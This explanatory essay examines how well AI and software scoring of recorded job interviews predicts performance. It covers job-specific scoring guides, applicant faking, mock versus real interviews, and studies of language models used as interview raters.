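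Some products estimate a trait that is itself used to predict job performance. *Better job application systems* (2025) has a subtitle about assessing "measures of job performance" from video interviews, but its prototype estimates general mental ability. Software that reproduced an ability test perfectly would predict performance only as well as the test does, a correlation of 0.31 by Sackett's estimate.

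### A much higher figure, for leaders

Bronkhorst and Becker (2026) report far stronger prediction in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*. They studied written answers to business simulations, in which candidates for leadership jobs respond to problems with customers, money, projects and staff. They report correlations of 0.63 to 0.73 between the software's scores and human assessors' scores, and of 0.51 to 0.54 between the software's scores and outcomes outside the simulation.

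*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the developers built the software. They collected answers from 15,411 applicants to 283 companies, about 2,200 words from each person. A program grouped words that tended to occur together into 38 themes, and psychologists interpreted each theme as a competency, such as strategic thinking. Experts then labelled examples of each competency, and the software learned to find more of them. It did this accurately, with precision and recall above 0.9, but those figures measure only how well it matched the experts' labels.

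In the first test, three assessors with more than 30 years' experience each scored 1,168 new applicants, and the software's overall scores correlated 0.63 with theirs. There is much less data on job outcomes. One of the two remaining tests used 80 leaders at a manufacturing company and found a correlation of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.66. Bronkhorst also works for an assessment firm, Evalex Talent Solutions.

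Even the bottom of that range is higher than the usual result for human assessors in this kind of exercise. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues pooled, assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates handle simulated work, had an uncorrected correlation of only 0.20 with performance ratings. The difference may come from the software, or from 2,200 words being a much better sample of a person than 43 seconds of speech. But Dolan describes the outcome as career progression, which is easier to predict from business writing than job performance is. People who have managed for twenty years usually hold more senior posts and know more about how to answer questions on budgets and staff. A score could reflect that experience, and so correlate with seniority, without helping an employer judge which of two equally experienced candidates would lead better.

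## What difference does it make to specify the job?

At each of the five employers in HireVue's study, a job analysis determined which competencies the software would score, whereas the MIT students answered questions for no particular job. A rater who doesn't know the job can't judge whether an answer shows the skills the job needs. The rater can only compare the answer with a general idea of a good candidate, which for most people is probably someone who talks fluently, looks lively and smiles, all of which a recording shows.

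Wiesner (1992), in *Development of Employment Interview Technology*, reviewed decades of research on unstructured interviews and described the same habit. Interviewers compared applicants with a stereotype of the ideal candidate, preferred people who seemed like themselves and tended to decide early. In one of the review's examples, an applicant notices a golf trophy in the interviewer's office and chats about golf for most of the interview. The interviewer ends up liking the applicant without learning anything relevant to the job. A recorded interview prevents this kind of conversation, but a rater can still form a good impression that has nothing to do with the job.

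### One answer, two jobs

Two invented applicants, Marek and Joan, have both worked at a tool-hire shop. The interview question is about a time when a customer was in a hurry.

Marek tells his story quickly and with a grin. A builder came in at closing time on a Friday wanting to hire a scaffold tower whose safety check had expired the day before. Marek asked what the job was, looked the tower over, saw nothing wrong and hired it out at 10% off. The builder has come back every month since. Joan, who faced the same request, tells her story flatly, with long pauses. She refused, wrote the reason in the log and offered the builder a checked tower on Monday. He went to another shop.

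| What the rater knows | Marek | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| No job named | 5 | 3 |
| Sales trainee | 5 | 2 |
| Night-shift safety inspector | 1 | 5 |

The marks in the first row are a guess at what most people would give. The inspector works alone at night and has to stop people using equipment with expired checks, so Marek has described doing what the inspector is there to prevent. A model trained on the first row would rank Marek above Joan for both jobs. That ranking would be right for the sales trainee job, because most people's idea of a good candidate is close to their idea of a good salesperson. Labels made without a job in mind probably do least harm in jobs that are mostly talking to people.

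### What raters do with information about the job

In 1973, Langdale and Weitz tested how job information affects interviewers, and two other teams followed in 1974 and 1981. According to Wiesner's review, interviewers who knew more about the job gave more reliable and accurate ratings, and irrelevant information and stereotypes influenced them less. The gain in reliability is less impressive than the gain in accuracy, because a job description gives every rater the same list to look for, so they could agree more without judging any better.

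A later experiment varied the questions instead of the raters' knowledge. Wiesner (1992), in *The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale*, filmed interviews with recently hired caseworkers in a regional government's social services department. Each answered 12 questions based on a job analysis, such as one about dealing with a "difficult" person, and 12 generic questions that the department's interviewers often asked. Two of the generic questions, "What are your weaknesses?" and "Why should we hire you?", were much the same as two the MIT students had to answer.

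Ninety social work students then each watched one of three women and rated either her job-based answers or her generic ones. Some rated each answer as she gave it, others at the end. Some of those who saw the job-based answers had a scoring guide with sample answers, and everyone else had a plain scale from 1 to 5. Supervisors had rated the women's work after each had been in the job for at least half a year, judging one below average, one average and one above average. The table shows how strongly the students' scores correlated with the supervisors' ratings.

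| Questions and scale | Rated answer by answer | Rated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Job-based, with a scoring guide | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Job-based, plain scale | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Generic, plain scale | 0.12 | −0.06 |

On the plain scale, job-based questions averaged 0.52 and generic ones 0.03, a difference that is just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The table has no row for generic questions with a scoring guide because Wiesner thought it impossible to write a meaningful one. For example, a rater can't define a 5 for "What are your hobbies?" without knowing what the hobbies are supposed to show.

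Employers can't expect 0.85. Each figure rests on only 15 raters, and the experiment had only three interviewees, a larger problem that the significance test doesn't account for. Even if the job-based answers had contained no information, they would have put the three women in the right order by chance one time in six. The experiment is better evidence of how raters behave than of how well such questions predict job performance in general.

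The study's raters were all students training for social work, so they had a fair idea of the job whichever questions they heard, but answers to the generic questions gave them little to use. Giving new raters a job description with the MIT recordings would therefore probably help less than asking different questions in the interviews. How well the students agreed also depended on when they rated. On job-based questions with a plain scale, reliability was 0.86 for those who rated each answer as they went and 0.03 for those who waited until the end. With a scoring guide, it was 0.88 and 0.73. HireVue's raters had a guide and scored each answer right after watching it, while the MIT workers rated whole interviews on plain 7-point scales.

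Basing the questions on the job doesn't always help, though. Wiesner's review describes two studies from the 1970s that used questions based on a formal job analysis and got unimpressive results. In one of them, on police officers, the averaged ratings of separate qualities predicted performance reasonably well, but the interviewers' overall recommendations did not. The review attributes both studies' results to their rating scales, because the interviewers rated traits with bare numbers instead of rating each answer. That explanation fits the table above, but it was proposed after the results were known.

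### What the pooled studies add

A 1988 pooled analysis by Wiesner and Cronshaw had prompted the experiment. Its uncorrected averages were 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.17 for unstructured ones. Chance and measurement problems could explain all the variation among the unstructured results, but they left much of the variation among the structured ones unexplained. Wiesner suspected that some structured interviews did much better than others because their questions were more relevant to the job.

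McDaniel and colleagues later sorted interviews by the content of their questions. Situational interviews ask what the applicant would do in an imagined situation, such as having to choose between winning a prize for cutting costs and helping a colleague who is about to make the company a large profit. Job-related interviews ask about past behaviour and experience relevant to the job. In psychological interviews, a psychologist tries to assess traits such as dependability.

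| Type of interview | Results pooled | People | Correlation with job performance, uncorrected | Corrected for noisy performance ratings | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational | 16 | 946 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Job-related, structured | 89 | 11,801 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Job-related, unstructured | 34 | 8,985 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Psychological | 14 | 1,381 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

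The ranking people often quote from the last column is 0.50 for situational interviews, 0.39 for all job-related interviews combined and 0.29 for psychological ones. It partly reflects structure, because every situational interview was structured and most psychological ones were not. The uncorrected gap is only 0.03 between situational and structured job-related interviews, and also 0.03 between psychological and unstructured job-related ones. Chance could easily produce either gap, because the first and last rows include so few people.

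The last column also depends on the range-restriction factor of 1.47 that Sackett's group rejected in 2022. Without it, the figures fall by about 30% but stay in the same order, because the correction raises all four rows by similar proportions. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) note that three major pooled analyses all found structured interviews more valid, but by different amounts. After full correction, Wiesner and Cronshaw found validities of 0.63 for structured interviews and 0.20 for unstructured ones, while McDaniel's team found 0.44 and 0.33.

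When the outcome was performance in training rather than on the job, psychological interviews predicted it slightly better than job-related ones (0.40 against 0.36 after correction). One study supplied 74% of the people in the job-related group, so the comparison depends heavily on that study. Still, general traits could plausibly matter more while someone is learning a job than once they are doing it.

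Every interview in this table was for a job. McDaniel's team included only studies of employees and applicants, not college students, and even the psychologists in the last row were assessing people for a real position. The table therefore probably understates what an interviewer loses by having no job in mind.

### How a job becomes a scoring guide

The usual first step is to collect critical incidents, occasions when somebody in the job did notably well or badly. For the night-shift inspector, a supervisor might recall one inspector who shut down a line over a missing machine guard while the shift manager shouted, and another who signed a check sheet without leaving the office. People who know the job then sort the incidents into a few competencies. HireVue uses a fixed list of 15 competencies, and the job analysis for each of its five employers narrowed this list to between one and five.

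An interview question can ask about the past or about an imagined situation. Wiesner's review gives an example of each, both about having one's judgement challenged. One asks the applicant to imagine that, on their first day as a purchasing manager, an older subordinate questions their decision in front of smirking staff. The other asks for a real occasion when somebody challenged a decision the applicant was unsure about. HireVue included an existing question in its training data only if two psychologists agreed that it was well structured and would bring out the intended behaviour.

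The last step is to describe what low, middle and high answers look like. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* sets out how HireVue did this. Two psychologists drafted the descriptions from job-analysis incidents, earlier research and studies of job performance. Groups of three to five others revised them, and a technical writer checked the wording. The result was 216 statements, between 12 and 18 for each competency. The psychologists then found recorded answers from real applicants to illustrate all five levels of the scale. For the invented tool-hire question, guides for the two jobs might look like this:

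| Mark | Safety inspector: keeping to a rule under pressure | Sales trainee: winning a customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipped the check or let someone else skip it | Sent the customer away without asking what they needed |
| 3 | Refused, but kept no record and offered nothing else | Supplied what the customer asked for |
| 5 | Refused, recorded why and offered a safe alternative | Found out what the customer needed, made the sale and kept the customer |

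These guides let a rater ignore Marek's grin and Joan's pauses, though they also leave things out. Most sales managers would object to Marek's expired safety check, but the sales guide doesn't mention it, so he still gets a 5.

Writing the scoring guide before anyone has seen the answers is safer. Wiesner finished the caseworkers' guides before filming so that the women's answers couldn't influence what counted as a good answer.

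Unlike in the inspector example, HireVue's descriptions are written for each competency rather than each job, so the guide for adaptability is the same for a shop assistant and an accountant. The raters had only the recorded answer, so they presumably didn't know which job the applicant wanted. The job therefore affects which scores are used, but not how the raters marked each answer. This arrangement still produced an average correlation of 0.24 with job performance, so raters can apparently give useful ratings without knowing the vacancy if they have job-relevant questions and a description of good behaviour.

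### One model for every job, or one for each?

The main argument for general models is that training a model takes a lot of data. HireVue's 30 raters each marked almost 2,500 answers to build its set of models. For a typical competency, the training data contained about seven questions with roughly 300 answers to each. Few employers could pay for that, and many don't have enough applicants. Hickman's work on sample sizes suggests that about 500 rated interviews are enough for most qualities, but an employer that hires two safety inspectors a year can't collect even that many.

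General models have a harder problem to learn, however. Liff and colleagues point out that applicants for shop work tend to give similar examples of learning a new skill, whereas a mix of retail, accounting and manufacturing applicants gives very different ones. They think job-specific models would probably match human ratings better, but their study includes only general models.

The general scores also overlap heavily. Across 48,252 assessments at 34 organisations, an applicant's scores on two different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average. This limits how much a job analysis can change. If every pair of competencies correlates at 0.58, and two employers each average five competencies with none in common, the correlation between their two rankings of the same applicants is

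5 × 0.58 / (1 + 4 × 0.58) = 0.87

An applicant in the top half for one job would have about an 84% chance of being in the top half for the other, although the two employers share no competency. Some of this overlap is real, because people who are good at one thing are often good at another, but some probably comes from the method. Before building its 15 competency models, HireVue adjusted its language model to predict ratings of communication, and all 15 use the resulting features. The researchers suspect that the shared method has a strong effect. Marek and Joan would probably rank in the same order for both jobs unless the safety score had a lot of weight.

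A job-specific model can go wrong in a different way, by favouring people who already do the job. The French model may have done this when it gave weight to the names of banks.

HireVue's custom model for technology sales predicted performance better (0.42) than its standard score did for insurance sales (0.27). But the jobs, employers and outcomes all differ, so the type of model may not explain the gap.

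Whether a general model is good enough for a particular job depends largely on how differently people would mark the same answers with that job in mind. Let a be the general score's correlation with marks from a general guide, and c the correlation between the shared opinions of two panels, one using the general guide and the other the job's own. If the two panels are equally reliable, and the score relates to the job's marks only through what the panels have in common, then

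correlation of the general score with the job's marks = a × c

If a is 0.66, a × c is 0.59 when c is 0.9 and 0.33 when c is 0.5. A job-specific model that reached only 0.45 because it had little data would do worse in the first case and better in the second. An employer could estimate c before paying for any model by having the two panels mark the same couple of hundred answers. For call-centre work, c might well be close to 0.9, but a safety inspector's supervisor could disagree with the general panel about many candidates like Marek.

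## Do scores learned from mock interviews hold when a job is at stake?

Developers need interviews to train a scoring model on, and mock interviews are the easiest to get. Students record them for course credit and online workers for a few dollars, and both can agree in advance to let researchers use the videos. An employer then applies the model to people who need the job. Marek, who hired out the scaffold tower with the expired safety check, might cheerfully tell a researcher that story, but in an interview for the inspector's job he would probably leave out the expired check or pick a different story.

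### What changes when the job is real

People's effort probably differs less between mock and real interviews than one might expect, even though a volunteer can get paid for talking for thirty seconds and an applicant has a reason to prepare. The students who recorded mock interviews for Hickman and colleagues' personality study seem to have treated them as serious practice. Many spent a long time preparing or re-recorded their answers, sometimes more than three times.

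Anxiety also rises, and more for some people than for others. It affects speaking speed and pauses, which many models measure.

Applicants also have more reason to promote themselves. Psychologists distinguish honest self-promotion, such as stressing a skill one has, from faking, which means exaggerating or inventing one. Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020) conclude in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* that most applicants fake at least a little. Ruth, the claims handler, lost marks because she described what her team did. With a job at stake, she might say she sorted out the billing error herself, and a rater following the guide would give her a 4 instead of a 2.

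Finally, mock and real interviews draw different people. Most people invited to Amazon's recorded exercise didn't take part, and most applicants asked to record an interview in the American hiring experiment didn't finish it. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.50 with raters' marks among volunteers, and applicants' scores are a fifth less spread out because people who would answer badly don't apply. By the range-restriction formula from the section on job performance, the correlation among applicants would be 0.42, even if everyone behaved the same way in both settings.

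### Equal shifts and unequal ones

Call a person's score in a mock interview M, and the score the same person would get with a job at stake R. Then

R = M + c + D

where c is the average change across everyone, and D is the difference between this person's change and that average.

The average change c does not affect the ranking or any correlation. It matters only if the employer sets a fixed pass mark from mock data. A mark that passes 10% of mock interviewees would pass 22% of real applicants if they all scored half a standard deviation higher than they would in a mock interview.

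D can do more damage. Take the 0.24 correlation between HireVue's scores and job performance, and suppose for illustration that it came from mock interviews. If D is unrelated to both M and performance, and its variance is half that of M, then R has 1.5 times the variance of M but no more information about performance. The correlation becomes

0.24 / √1.5 = 0.20

A person in the top half of the scores would then have a 56% chance of being in the top half for performance, down from 58%. That is a mild loss, but it depends on D being unrelated to performance. If D's variance is k times that of M, and D correlates f with performance, the general formula is

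corr(R, Y) = (0.24 + f√k) / √(1 + k)

| Correlation between D and job performance (f) | Correlation between score and performance, with k = ½ |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.10 | 0.14 |
| −0.20 | 0.08 |

f could be positive in some sales jobs, since someone who works out what an interviewer wants to hear may do the same with customers. But Melchers and colleagues report that faking is substantially related to personality, including conscientiousness and honesty. Conscientious people tend to do better at work, so if they also exaggerate less, f is negative.

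Even when f is zero, the employer disproportionately hires the people who gained most from the stakes. If it hires the top tenth by R, their average D is about one standard deviation above the average for all applicants.

### What faking does to personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied the effects of faking most thoroughly in personality questionnaires. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pooled 20 studies in which the same people completed a test once as applicants and once with nothing at stake. As applicants, people described themselves moderately more favorably, and their scores were slightly less spread out.

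In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared how well the questionnaires predicted outcomes. Across separate studies, the average validity was 0.17 in low-stakes settings and 0.13 in high-stakes ones, about a quarter lower. In matched studies, it was 0.27 and 0.12, a drop of more than half. The matched figures are more troubling because matching removes many other differences between the studies, such as the job and the test.

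Treating D as random noise added to an honest score can't explain the matched result. Noise that lowered 0.27 to 0.12 would make applicants' scores more than twice as spread out, but in the pooled studies of real applicants the spread shrank slightly. More likely, the people with the least flattering honest answers raise them the most, which narrows the real differences between applicants.

Other researchers also find a loss in validity, but they differ on its size. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found average differences in validity of 0.05 or more for the five main traits. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, also conclude that the pooled evidence supports a decline.

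An interview should be harder to fake than a questionnaire, because inventing a believable, detailed two-minute story about a long project takes much more skill than ticking "strongly agree" next to "I am always prepared." Hickman and colleagues note that interviews rated by people appear less fakeable than self-descriptions, but that this may not hold when software does the rating. Loy's advice to treat low-stakes evidence as provisional until there are results from motivated applicants is still sensible for interviews.

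### Three mock samples and a retest

Hickman's personality study is the most thorough test of whether an interview model works outside the sample it was trained on. The researchers scored the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience.

| Sample | Interviewees | What they talked about | Usable interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical Turk workers, paid $1 or $2 | A personal story or opinion, or a dream job and a setback | 324 |
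| 2 | Students, for course credit | Themselves, leadership and teamwork | 432 |
| 3 | Students, for course credit | Five questions, one aimed at each trait | 317 |
| 4 (retest) | Students, for course credit | Six questions, the same on both occasions | 99 |

The first three samples total 1,073 people. Three doctoral students in organisational psychology rated sample 1, and at least four undergraduate assistants rated each interview in samples 2 and 3. The researchers trained one model per trait for each sample and each kind of label (raters' judgements or self-descriptions), which made 30 models. They then applied each model to the samples it was not trained on.

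The scores from models trained on raters' judgements correlated with those judgements at 0.41 on average for held-out people from the same sample, and at 0.37 for the other samples, which used different questions. The change varied by trait. Extraversion stayed at about 0.64, but with the models from sample 2, agreeableness fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and conscientiousness rose from 0.41 to 0.52. The scores from models trained on self-descriptions had almost no correlation with self-descriptions in new samples (about 0.07).

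This is good news for vendors that let employers write their own questions. Only the questions changed between samples 2 and 3, while both the questions and the kind of people changed between sample 1 and the others. But nobody in any sample was trying to get a job, so the 0.37 doesn't measure how well a model works on applicants.

In the retest, the 99 students recorded the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average. The researchers correlated each model's scores on the two occasions, and also correlated one model's scores from the first occasion with a different model's scores from the second. This cross-model correlation is a stricter test because it can be high only if two models trained on different people measure the same quality.

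| Trait | Agreement with raters, same sample | Same model, two occasions | Different models, two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Scores for emotional stability were barely consistent between the two interviews, even though neither had any consequences. Nerves in a real interview would probably affect this trait's scores the most. Extraversion scores held up on every test, probably because people can hear and see the trait.

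High repeatability doesn't show that a score measures the intended trait. The emotional stability models trained on self-descriptions had a retest correlation of 0.76, among the highest in the study, yet their scores correlated about 0.10 with how people in other samples described their own emotional stability. The models measured something steady about a person, but apparently not emotional stability.

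### Grades, test scores and easy cues

The students in samples 2 and 3 also reported their grades and their scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests. The researchers compared these with trait scores from models trained on the other samples. Conscientiousness scores had correlations of 0.09 to 0.22 with ACT results, and extraversion scores had correlations of 0.12 to 0.22 with school grades. Students with higher agreeableness scores tended to do worse on SAT maths, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.25.

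The scores had almost no relation to college grades. No single trait score correlated significantly with grades, and all five together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation. This finding matters more than the test results for judging an interview score. Grades come closest to job performance, since other people award them over months for sustained work.

The link with test scores may come from vocabulary. In all three samples, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with a larger share of long words, and people with large vocabularies also do well on verbal tests. That would explain why the conscientiousness scores were related to entrance test scores but not to college grades, though the study can't confirm it.

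Several of the cues would be easy to imitate. The extraversion models gave higher scores to people who talked more, faster and louder, and who varied their smiles. In every sample, the agreeableness models gave higher scores for phrases containing "help". The word stem "creativ" had the largest weight in the openness model from sample 1. An applicant who has read about this can call an ordinary project creative and mention helping people in every answer. Hickman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether people could fake such scores, and recommended tests with real or simulated applicants.

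### Applying the models to real applicants

Stevenor and colleagues trained models on transcripts and interviewers' ratings from mock interviews, then used them to score the personality of 107 applicants in real interviews. They built the models using RoBERTa (the language model that HireVue also adapted) and a list of the words each person used.

The scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' descriptions of themselves or their referees' descriptions of them. The scores and the interviewers' ratings were also related in much the same way to the applicants' behaviour in the interview, their backgrounds and how hireable they seemed. So some of what a model learns from volunteers carries over to applicants, at least when judged by agreement with interviewers.

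With 107 people, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% range of 0.34 to 0.63, so the study could easily miss a moderate drop in correlation from mock to real interviews. The scores also separated the five traits poorly, although the interviewers, the applicants and the referees did no better. Scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words a person spoke, so anything that makes an applicant talk longer would tend to raise those four scores.

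In a second study, the researchers compared the scores with supervisors' later ratings of 25 people's work and found weak to moderate correlations, none of them statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual level. If the true correlation were 0.24, like HireVue's, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. If it were zero, a third of such studies would still find a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2. An observed correlation of 0.24 would be compatible with true values from −0.17 to 0.58.

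So the second study isn't evidence for or against the scores. An employer would need performance ratings for about 134 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. Detecting the drop from 0.24 to 0.20 in the worked example would take more than 7,000 people interviewed with a job at stake and as many without, because the difference is so small.

### Candidates who know that software is marking them

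Mock interviewees usually expect a researcher to watch the video, whereas many applicants now know or suspect that software will score it. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, from the University of St.Gallen, describes twelve studies with over 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them tended to play up their analytical side and play down feelings and intuition.

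*From Opacity to Transparency* (2026), by Akshat Lakhiwal and three co-authors, reports eight studies of recorded interviews, including two main experiments. In the first of these, some interviewees expected a human evaluator, some expected an AI, and some expected an AI and received an explanation of how it worked. Those who expected an unexplained AI reported more stress and more deceptive self-promotion than those who expected a person. Those who received the explanation reported about as much of both as those who expected a person.

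According to the University of Georgia's account of the work, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), the researchers told this group that the system would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and certain keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. Lakhiwal's interpretation is that people who don't know the criteria try everything they can think of, while those who do know can answer normally. An explanation that listed the actual keywords might have a different effect.

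The AI tool gave candidates who exaggerated their qualifications the same marks as candidates who truthfully claimed the same ones, so its scores still contained all of D. Human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down, which removed some of D from their ratings, and gave their highest ratings to candidates who seemed authentic.

In the second experiment, evaluators who could see the AI's scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement. This weakens the common defence that these tools are safe because a recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who could have spotted the exaggeration may stop looking for it after seeing the AI's score.

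These experiments also have limits. The first used an invented vacancy, so nobody could win or lose a job. *From Opacity to Transparency* describes the vacancy in its appendix as a managerial position in the participant's own field. Smaller studies don't all agree on the direction of the effect either. In an online mock interview with 124 people, most of them German students, those who expected automatic marking reported less deception and gave shorter answers than those who expected a human rater. They may have seen no point in trying to impress a machine. Changing who marks the interview can change the answers, and by different amounts for different people.

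### Instructions and time limits matter too

Research interviews can differ from employers' interviews in other ways besides the stakes. *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience* (Orji, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Neuchâtel, reports four studies of these other differences.

The fourth study is the most relevant to stakes. Orji varied whether the wording of the question prompted people to think of their peak performance, and whether they had time to prepare. With the prompt, people got higher interview marks, told more stories and used more emotional language. Preparation time made no difference to any of these. Interview marks predicted contextual job performance, such as helping colleagues and taking on extra work, but how well they did so depended on both the wording and the preparation time.

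Preparation time did not change the average score, but it did affect what the scores predicted. An employer that checked only average scores after redesigning its interview would miss this. The prompt pushes people to describe their best achievement, while a supervisor sees their everyday work. Having a job at stake may have the same effect, but more strongly.

In another study, Orji gave people one, three or five minutes for each answer. Marks were highest at three minutes, partly because the limit changed how long people spoke. Orji found that many people sound as if they have finished, see that time remains, and carry on. Raters gave the full recordings lower marks than the same recordings cut at the first ending. A model like Stevenor's, whose scores rise with the number of words, could well give the full recordings higher marks. A developer who trained such a model on one-minute answers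 and sold it to an employer that allows five would run into this problem even if nobody exaggerated.

### What mock interviews are good for

HireVue trained its standard models on recordings of real applicants, so the models don't have to generalize from low-stakes interviews to high-stakes ones. Most university researchers can't do that, and mock interviews have advantages for them.

The main advantage of mock interviews is that researchers can control the conditions. Hickman's team could assign students at random to record at home or in a laboratory, and to describe a past event or an imagined one. An employer could hardly do that with people competing for the same vacancy, and rejected applicants would have grounds to complain if it did. *Beyond traditional interviews* included ratings of how attractive each person was. Those ratings help to reveal whether looks influence the scores, but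 they would be a liability in an employer's hiring files.

Mock interviews also avoid the selective-labels problem. Nobody gets rejected, so a researcher can compare scores with grades or later ratings for everyone who agrees to share them.

Privacy is also a concern, because applicants who want the job can't refuse to share their videos as freely as volunteers, who lose nothing by refusing. In Hickman's third sample, 110 of the 317 students let their videos be shared with other researchers, who can now check the ratings. Employers rarely have that kind of consent from applicants, so outsiders usually have to trust the vendor's own analysis.

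## What changes when a language model does the scoring?

Researchers rely on mock interviews largely because a fitted model needs hundreds of rated answers to learn from. A general-purpose language model can score an answer without any rated examples, using a prompt that contains the answer and a scoring guide like the one for the safety inspector. Rewriting the guide changes the scoring right away. An employer that hires two inspectors a year, far too few to train a model on, can therefore get scores specific to that job.

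The developer still has to find out whether the scores are any good, usually by comparing them with human ratings. Ratings from crowd workers and trained raters used to be the training data and are now the benchmark, so the validity problem remains. A high correlation with those ratings is still not direct evidence that the scores predict job performance.

Human opinion also enters the score in two less visible ways. First, where the scoring guide is vague ("communicates well"), the score depends on what the model learned in its general training, from huge amounts of text and many people's ratings of its replies. Few of those people were judging job interviews. Second, developers seldom keep the first prompt they write. If they try twenty and choose the one that best matches the raters, they have fitted the prompt to the ratings, much as developers of older systems fitted weights. The match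 will look better than it is unless they check it on answers they didn't use to choose the prompt.

### Does the answer contain enough evidence to score?

Ruth, the invented claims handler, described what her team did about a billing error. Her answer doesn't show whether she solves problems well or badly, and a scale from 1 to 5 has no score for insufficient evidence.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested a method that can decline to give a verdict. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 540 interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each scenario, it wrote answers that showed the skill, showed bad practice or left out the necessary information, with three wordings of each. The final test used 216 of the answers.

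The simplest method asked the model for marks from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An average of 3 or more meant "advance", 1.5 or less meant "do not advance", and anything between meant no verdict. The second method replaced the marks with three labels: positive evidence, negative evidence or not enough evidence. The third also checked that the passages quoted in support appeared in the answer. The full method added a stability rule, which withheld the verdict from all three wordings if they had the same content but did not all get the same verdict.

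| Method | Answers with a verdict | Verdicts that disagreed with the reference | Answers without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.95%) | 62 |
| Evidence labels | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) | 16 |
| Evidence labels and quotation check | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) | 21 |
| Full method | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) | 32 |

The plain method had the fewest disagreements with the reference, but it also left the most answers undecided. The reference had a verdict for all but 22 answers, so the plain method could have decided at least 40 more. The full method decided 30 more answers than the plain one and had four more disagreements. With counts this small, the difference between their disagreement rates, 1.95% for the plain method and 3.8% for the full one, could easily be due to chance.

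The stability rule helped little. It withheld 11 verdicts, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five groups in which two wordings got "advance" and the third got no verdict, so the rule withheld both "advance" verdicts. The quotation check rejected very little, and it confirms only that the quoted words occur. Ruth's "we untangled the billing error" would pass, though it doesn't show what Ruth herself did.

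A bigger weakness is that models of the same family wrote the answers and made most of the reference labels, with no independent person to settle doubtful cases. The percentages therefore measure how far one kind of model agrees with itself under different instructions. Alsayed says that the study does not establish validity for real recruitment. The most useful result is probably that all six unjustified "advance" verdicts from the evidence-label method went to answers meant to lack the necessary information, which suggests that the model tends to fill gaps in the candidate's favour.

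### The same answer, scored again

A language model may score the same transcript differently each time, unlike a regression, because it draws the words of its reply from a probability distribution. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, an audit posted in July 2026, measured this effect in nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers took ten questions about past behaviour, each with one model answer, from a popular interview-preparation page. They had each language model rate the answers on five levels from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", 10 to 50 times per setting, with randomness set as low as the model allowed. The prompt named a company and a level of seniority but gave no scoring guide, so the test resembles a recruiter pasting an answer into a chat window more than a carefully built product.

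Of the 4,600 ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", 14.0% "Leaning No Hire" and 8.4% "Hire". "Strong Hire" made up 0.43%, and no model ever chose "No Hire". The audit summarises this with the effective number of categories,

exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of ratings in each category. The result would be 5 if the models used all five levels equally and 1 if they used only one. It was 2.03. The researchers call this the collapse of the scale, but the ten answers were all popular examples of how to answer well. Giving ten similar answers a similar mark may be correct. To show that the models can't use the whole scale, the researchers would have needed some terrible answers and some brilliant ones.

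Repeatability varied a great deal, from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. The text reports that only one model passes the usual threshold of 0.75, but the table of results shows three. These figures are easy to misread, because this kind of reliability is roughly

variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between repeats)

GPT-5.4-mini gave the same score again on 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the run, while Gemini 3 Flash did so on only 20%. But GPT-5.4-mini's reliability was 0.34 and Gemini's was 0.73. GPT-5.4-mini gave nearly every answer the same score, so even small changes between repeats were large relative to the differences between answers. An employer should ask for both figures, because a model that gives everybody a 3 repeats its scores perfectly but doesn't help choose between candidates.

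Averaging several runs removes most of the random variation in a model's scores. In the audit's worst case, the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores was 0.42 points, which falls to 0.13 for the average of ten runs. But averaging runs of the same model does not remove any bias the model has toward certain kinds of answers.

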